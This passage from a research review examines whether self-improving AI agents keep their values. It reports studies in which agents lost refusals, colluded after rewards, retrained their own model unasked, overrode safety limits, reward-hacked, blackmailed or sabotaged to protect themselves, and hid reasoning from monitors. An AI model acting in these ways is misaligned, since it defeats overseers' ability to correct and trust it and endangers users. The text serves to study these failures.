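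*What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, November 2026) reports an experiment in which models edited the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest and more diligent in protecting people from harm. They all also gave the wellbeing of users and society more weight than that of the company that had created them. Naam, a computer scientist and science fiction author, calls the result surprisingly positive. Naam has a stake in the question, having argued in *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026) that many widely available AI models would be safer than a few under tight control.

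The models may agree because developers train most of them to be honest and to avoid harm, so a model that can edit its principles may write down more of what training has already taught it to approve of. A new rule is a stated value, which may or may not affect the model's choices. To test whether it does, researchers could give some copies of a model the old document and others the edited one, then offer both groups choices in which honesty would cost the company money. If both groups were equally honest, the edit would have described the model's values without changing them.

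Whether the edits count as drift depends on which earlier values they are compared with. If a model already cared more about users than about its developer, it would endorse a document that ranked them in that order, but a developer who had deliberately chosen a different order might not, even if the new one is better for everyone else.

These edits and the new boundaries in the desert are consistent with the idea that a model's revisions tend towards what its training favours. If so, an editable self-description would do little to keep values stable, because it would follow the values already in the weights. An agent whose weights had changed might rewrite its file to match, much as people adjust their memories of old opinions to fit their new ones. The file would then describe the current agent accurately but would not help anyone restore the earlier one.

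### Right answers, wrong action

An unaltered file can also fail to guide an agent. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a language model's decision depends on what the software supplies at that moment, such as the text given to the model or a setting that disables a tool. So a commitment that exists only in storage has no effect on the decision.

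Perrier and Bennett therefore distinguish two ways an agent can have an identity over a period of time. In the first, occurrence, each part of the identity is active at some step. In the second, co-instantiation, all the parts are active together in at least one step. Co-instantiation implies occurrence, but not the reverse. They illustrate this with a three-part identity.

| Step | Name | Role | Constraint |
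|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| 2 | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| 3 | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

The agent's name, role and constraint each appear at some point during the three steps, so the agent passes any test that looks for them one at a time. But it never has all three at the same step, so it makes every decision with at least one missing.

An agent can therefore describe itself correctly and act otherwise. Suppose the upgraded mind runs on such software, and its identity includes operating the floodgates and warning residents before it opens one. If someone asks what its job is or what it must never do, the software retrieves the job description or the rule about warnings, and the mind answers correctly. But when the river rises, the software searches its memory for material about water levels. It finds last year's measurements and the gate controls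 but not the rule about warnings, so the mind opens the gate without warning residents who are still at home.

Perrier and Bennett propose two scores based on this difference. Weak persistence is the share of time windows in which every part appears at some step, and strong persistence is the share in which all the parts appear at the same step. For example, an agent might have two rules, one active only on even-numbered steps and the other only on odd-numbered ones. Both rules appear in any window of two or more steps, so weak persistence is 100%. They never appear at the same step, so strong persistence is 0%, and the agent will fail every task that requires it to apply both rules at once.

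More memory can make this worse. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so long passages retrieved from memory may push out part of the self-description. The agent might then recall each part of its identity at some point in a long session, but have all the parts available at once less often than an agent without retrieval.

In another example, an agent tells a user that it never stores personal data while its memory software is saving the whole conversation to disk. The model produces this claim because it fits the agent's description, and the model has no access to what the software is doing. An agent can keep repeating such claims while its real settings change, so an unchanged self-description is poor evidence that its conduct has stayed the same.

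These are logical results about a simplified model of an agent. They prove that an agent could talk consistently about itself and still fail in these ways, but they don't show that such failures are common. Perrier and Bennett say the next step is to measure both scores in real systems.

Tallam uses Perrier and Bennett's distinction to argue that restoring the careful description didn't restore careful behaviour because the parts of the old identity were back but no longer worked together when the agent made a decision. This explanation fits Tallam's experiment only loosely. Perrier and Bennett define a part as active if its text is in front of the model in a way that can affect the next output. The careful description met that definition, since the software had loaded it and it lowered the score for decisiveness. The memories were active too, and they seem to have outweighed it. Having every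 part present at the moment of decision may be necessary for a self-description to guide an agent, but Tallam's result suggests that it isn't enough.

They also show that a correction can restore only the parts of an identity that it can change. If ten parts have drifted and new instructions can change three of them, instructions alone can restore at most 30% of what was lost, however often they are repeated. This result fits the experiment better, because Tallam's correction changed the description but not the memories.

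Perrier and Bennett suggest building protection into the software instead of relying on instructions. The software could keep the self-description permanently in the model's context, store commitments separately from the conversation, or block an action unless the relevant constraint is active. The last option would stop the mind from opening a floodgate until the rule about warnings had been loaded. But the software would check only for the rules on its list. If the mind could edit that list, it could replace the rule about residents with one about telescopes and still pass the check. The list would have to be stored where the mind can't change it, like the fixed profiles in the desert.

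## Do AI agents that improve themselves keep the values they started with?

Some agents change much more than a description of themselves. They store lessons from past tasks, build their own tools or retrain the model they run on, usually to get better at a job. An agent that planned far ahead would have reason to check that such changes don't change its goals, but the agents in the main experiments only tried to do their tasks well. Researchers then tested whether the agents still behaved safely.

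Safe behaviour is only a partial measure of values. If an agent used to refuse to write malicious software and now writes it, it may care less about the harm, or it may have become worse at recognising harmful requests.

### Four ways to change an agent

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four parts of an agent that can change as it improves: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the steps it uses to handle a task).

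To study changes to the model, the researchers tested a method called Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems, solves them and learns from whether its answers work. Every model tested gave fewer safe responses to harmful requests after training itself. When the researchers repeated the training on two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. After this self-training, 59.5% of one model's responses were safe. Further safety training raised this to 62.75%, still below its original level.

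The self-made training material contained nothing openly harmful. A mind might similarly lose some of its concern for a town while practising only mathematics. But the model that ended at 59.5% was a base model, which developers had not yet trained to behave in particular ways, so it had fewer settled values to lose.

Memory changed an agent's behaviour without any change to its weights. The agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of programming tasks three times and wrote down the strategies it learned. Shao and colleagues then asked it for malicious code, with and without access to those strategies. They also tested an agent whose workflow had gone through 20 rounds of automatic improvement at programming.

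| What changed | Refusals before | Refusals after | Harmful requests fulfilled before | Harmful requests fulfilled after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 99.4% | 54.4% | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow | 36.3% | 5.6% | 54.4% | 83.1% |

Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, which reversed a little over a quarter of the earlier drop.

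Memory can also change an agent suddenly. A simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily until about the sixtieth round of conversations, when its safety dropped sharply. It had recently received a high rating after giving a customer an unreasonable refund, and it then treated refunds as the way to earn high ratings. This result comes from one agent, tested on ten questions at a time, but it suggests that a single rewarded episode can affect an agent more than dozens of ordinary ones.

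The improved workflow had the model attempt each task three times and then picked one answer. The selection step tended to favour more detailed answers, which for a harmful request could mean more dangerous ones. The agent therefore became less safe even though the model had not changed. Suppose the upgraded mind asked three copies of itself for a flood plan and always chose the most ambitious one. The mind would take more risks with the town, even though each copy might care about the town as much as ever.

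The results for tools are weaker evidence about values. Agents built or used tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but most of these failures were security flaws that a well-meaning programmer could also miss.

### When breaking a rule pays

*Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong et al., 2026) describes how an agent rewarded for breaking a rule can come to break it routinely. The agent starts with an empty history and makes a choice, such as whether to follow a rule. The environment returns a result and a reward, and the software adds both to the history, which the agent reads before choosing again. If breaking the rule keeps bringing higher rewards, the history fills with examples that favour breaking it, and these gradually influence the agent's choices more than its training does, even though its weights stay the same.

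In one experiment on mathematics problems, an agent lost 0.2 points for working out an answer directly and 0.7 for using a coding tool. A correct answer earned 1.2 points on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. If an agent can solve an easy problem either way, it gains 1.0 point without the tool and 0.5 with it. On a hard problem, using the tool increases the agent's expected score if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

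Han and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use the tool when appropriate. They then gave the original model and both copies easy problems and tested them on hard ones.

| Version | Tool use at start | Tool use after five rounds | Accuracy at start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Trained on good and bad examples | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
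| Trained with rewards | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Both trained versions started ahead of the untrained one and finished slightly behind it. Using a tool is a habit rather than a value, and the agents were presumably still trying to answer correctly. They seem to have learned a shortcut from succeeding on easy problems, and it no longer helped them get the right answer.

In a second experiment, eight agents each decided whether to break the rules by colluding. Colluders multiplied their capital by 1.2 if enough agents joined in and by 0.8 if too few did. The other agents' capital stayed the same. When four colluders were enough, training against collusion reduced it from 76.8% to 57.1% or 35.7%, depending on the method. But early successes then made collusion more common. In one run, five agents colluded in the first round, seven in the second and all eight in the third.

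When success required six or eight colluders, early attempts failed and collusion often fell almost to zero. The shared history therefore supported whichever behaviour had worked, including the behaviour that training had favoured.

Training held up better in a third experiment, where groups of agents bargained over a number that some were assigned to raise and others to lower. A model trained to stick to its assigned side rarely abandoned it over six rounds, while untrained models abandoned theirs more and more often.

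### Useful lessons in the wrong place

Comparing an agent before and after it improves does not show whether its failures came from the improvement or from chance. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each self-improving agent with one that could not change. Both worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, health records and finances. The self-improving agents could revise their operating instructions, memory handling or tools, but not their weights.

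Each agent first did five ordinary tasks that rewarded efficiency or completeness, then faced five tests in which the habits it had learned could do harm. For example, an assistant that learned to combine a user's calendar, email and insurance records for a medical appointment might later reveal too much to an employer.

In the final set of tests, the self-improving agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 cases and the unchanging agents in none. That gap is much too large to take at face value, because the researchers had searched for tests that the unchanging agents passed and the improved ones failed. Across all candidate tests, the improved agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 times (32%) and the unchanging ones 833 times (24%). Even this smaller gap may exaggerate the difference, since the search kept revising tests to produce it.

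The improved agents also completed more of the final tests, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. Some of their failures came from rules that were too broad. Agents wrote instructions that applied to "all future" tasks and took priority over an earlier safety warning, or built a tool that hid private details only when asked. Like the overgeneral notes in Liang's experiments, these updates recorded a lesson without the conditions under which it was true.

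The agents' written reasoning changed too. Kimi K2.5, one of the three models tested, overrode a safety limit in 39.2% of its reasoning records with self-improvement, compared with 20.8% without it, and pointed out unsupported claims less than half as often. A monitor that read this reasoning flagged 56 of 79 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones, but it did worse when the fault was in a tool.

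Such monitoring may become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An outsider checking whether a more capable mind still cares about the town might therefore have less written reasoning to read.

### An agent that retrained its own model

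In September 2026, the AI security company Irregular published *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a study of an agent that changed the weights it would later run on. One model powered both the coding agent and an application the agent had to maintain. The application was supposed to translate plain English into an invented query language called kelp, but it initially got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent only that users were getting incorrect answers and that it should fix the problem.

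The agent decided that the shared model was at fault, retrained it and put the new version into service, though nobody had told it to train anything. Later instances of the agent ran on that version too. Agents were more likely to suggest retraining when they had the tools and weights for it, and less likely when an ordinary software fix was available. They were less reliable at completing the change than at proposing it.

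Irregular also showed that this kind of retraining can remove a refusal the model had learned, and that the loss affects every agent and service using the model. An agent could fully intend to follow Everitt's theory and still lose a refusal this way, because it can reject a harmful successor only if it foresees what training will do. Its records might not reveal the loss either, since a later instance could read a truthful entry about fixing the kelp translations without learning that the model had also lost a refusal.

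### How narrow training can change a whole character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect after training on incorrect answers in many other fields.

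The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and later training selects a helpful assistant from them. Insecure code fits a malicious or sarcastic character better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model towards that character as a whole. Researchers have found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to such characters, including one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening these patterns makes a model behave worse, and weakening them makes it behave better.

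In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four models and found that harmful training strengthened patterns linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those linked to being an assistant. By strengthening single patterns, they made well-behaved models give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the source of the patterns and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

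A shift to a darker character, which would leave the upgraded mind not caring about the town, may not be the whole explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training can also damage a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. In that case, the upgraded mind might have no settled character left, and could protect the town one day and neglect it the next.

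The change is often easy to reverse. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small amount of harmless training, even on an unrelated subject, can restore good behaviour. The helpful character had apparently remained in the model but lost its influence. Shao's self-trained model recovered far less after its safety training. Gradual erosion may therefore be harder to undo than a shift between characters, though the two studies used different models and tests.

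A model's description of itself can change along with its behavior. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes work by Vaugrante and colleagues in which models' self-assessments tracked how misaligned they had become. Unlike the amnesic patients who kept describing their former selves, these models gave self-descriptions that were useful evidence that something had changed.

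When a model learns to do something, the effect on its other behavior can depend on what it has learned that act means. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) recounts a 2025 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic observed emergent misalignment linked to reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the intended task). Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in chats but not when it acted as an agent. The misalignment disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the model's association between reward hacking and being bad.

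This result is relevant to life stories. A person who cheats once and concludes "I am a cheat" may go on to lie about other things, while someone who sees the same act as part of a game may not. The documents seem to have worked similarly, by changing what the behaviour implied about the character who did it. But they changed how the model understood a kind of act without changing its memory of its own past.

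### Teaching reasons and telling stories

Anthropic has also tried to train a better character directly. It had tested Claude 4 models in fictional dilemmas where they could blackmail an engineer or sabotage research to protect themselves or their goals, and the models sometimes did so. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of preventing this.

Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in a test reduced its misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, and to about 1% with more examples of this kind. But training on examples this similar to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits.

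In the best training material, which looked quite different from the test, a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave advice. Training on it matched the earlier improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in the audits. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Claude did not first rewrite each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

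Kutasov and colleagues also generated fiction about AIs that behaved well, often including the characters' thoughts and reasons for acting. None of the stories were about blackmail, but training on them together with documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. Stories about villains may supply the characters behind emergent misalignment, so it makes sense that stories about admirable AIs would strengthen better characters. In both cases, though, the stories are about someone other than the model, so they show that narrative can help form a model's character but not whether remembering its own history would protect that character.

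The model also didn't fully adopt the character it had learned about. It answered differently when researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believed. Klein's patient R.B. similarly did not feel that his memories were his own. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. A character that depends on a name could fail when an upgraded mind begins to think of itself as something new.

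Lindsey is less optimistic, writing that such training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov's failed attempt to train directly on the test is an example. Kutasov's better methods did carry over to new situations, but most of those were still fictional tests, and the experiments used mainly small and medium-sized models. Lindsey's team has been investigating real incidents in which AI systems, including Claude, attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. Both accounts can be true if good training extends a model's values somewhat beyond the situations it was trained on, but not reliably to every situation it will meet in use.

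### Keeping the upgrade the same and changing the story

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the learned character lasted through further training. They trained three of four versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then gave all four the same reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Those three versions kept their advantage throughout.

This experiment comes close to testing whether a life story protects values, because every version received the same later training. But that training was meant to make the models less harmful, so it reinforced values they already had. Those values might not last through training aimed only at ability, such as Shao's self-training. The documents also described Claude's principles and character rather than a life the model had lived through.

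In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) held the upgrade constant in a different way. They started with an agent that could handle simple customer-service tasks and had another model revise its workflow for complex ones. One version changed freely, while the other went through the same process with reminders of the original workflow's objectives, limits and ways of avoiding mistakes.

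| Model revising the workflow | Simple tasks, no reminders | Simple tasks, with reminders | Complex tasks, no reminders | Complex tasks, with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 52.8% | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.8% | 55.7% | 22.8% | 26.7% |

The reminders helped the agent keep its old abilities without preventing it from gaining new ones. An agent might keep its values in a similar way, although success at booking flights is an ability rather than a value. The reminders contained no history, however, so the result supports using a short statement of purpose at least as much as a life story.

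Yu and colleagues also worked out when learning a new task should make an agent worse at old ones. Suppose the agent is already doing as well as it can on its old tasks, so small changes in any direction either harm its performance on them or make no difference. For a small update, the extra error on the old tasks is about ½ × η² × *g*ᵀ*Hg*. Here η (eta) is the size of the step, *g* is the change needed for the new task, and *H* measures how sensitive the old tasks are to change in each direction.

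With only one direction, a step of 0.1, a pull of 2 from the new task and a sensitivity of 4 in the old tasks would give an extra error of ½ × 0.01 × 2² × 4 = 0.08. If the old tasks had no sensitivity in that direction, the extra error would be zero, however strong the pull. If values behave like abilities in this respect, an upgrade in astronomy could leave a mind's concern for its town unchanged, as long as the upgrade didn't change anything that concern depended on. But the calculation covers only small steps, and a radical enhancement would be a very large one.

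None of these studies gave otherwise identical agents different accounts of their own past, improved their abilities equally and then compared their values. Researchers could do this by adapting Shao's self-training experiment. They would teach some copies of an agent a history of their own choices, others only the principles behind those choices, and the rest neither. All the copies would then practise the same coding problems, and the researchers would test their conduct every ten steps.
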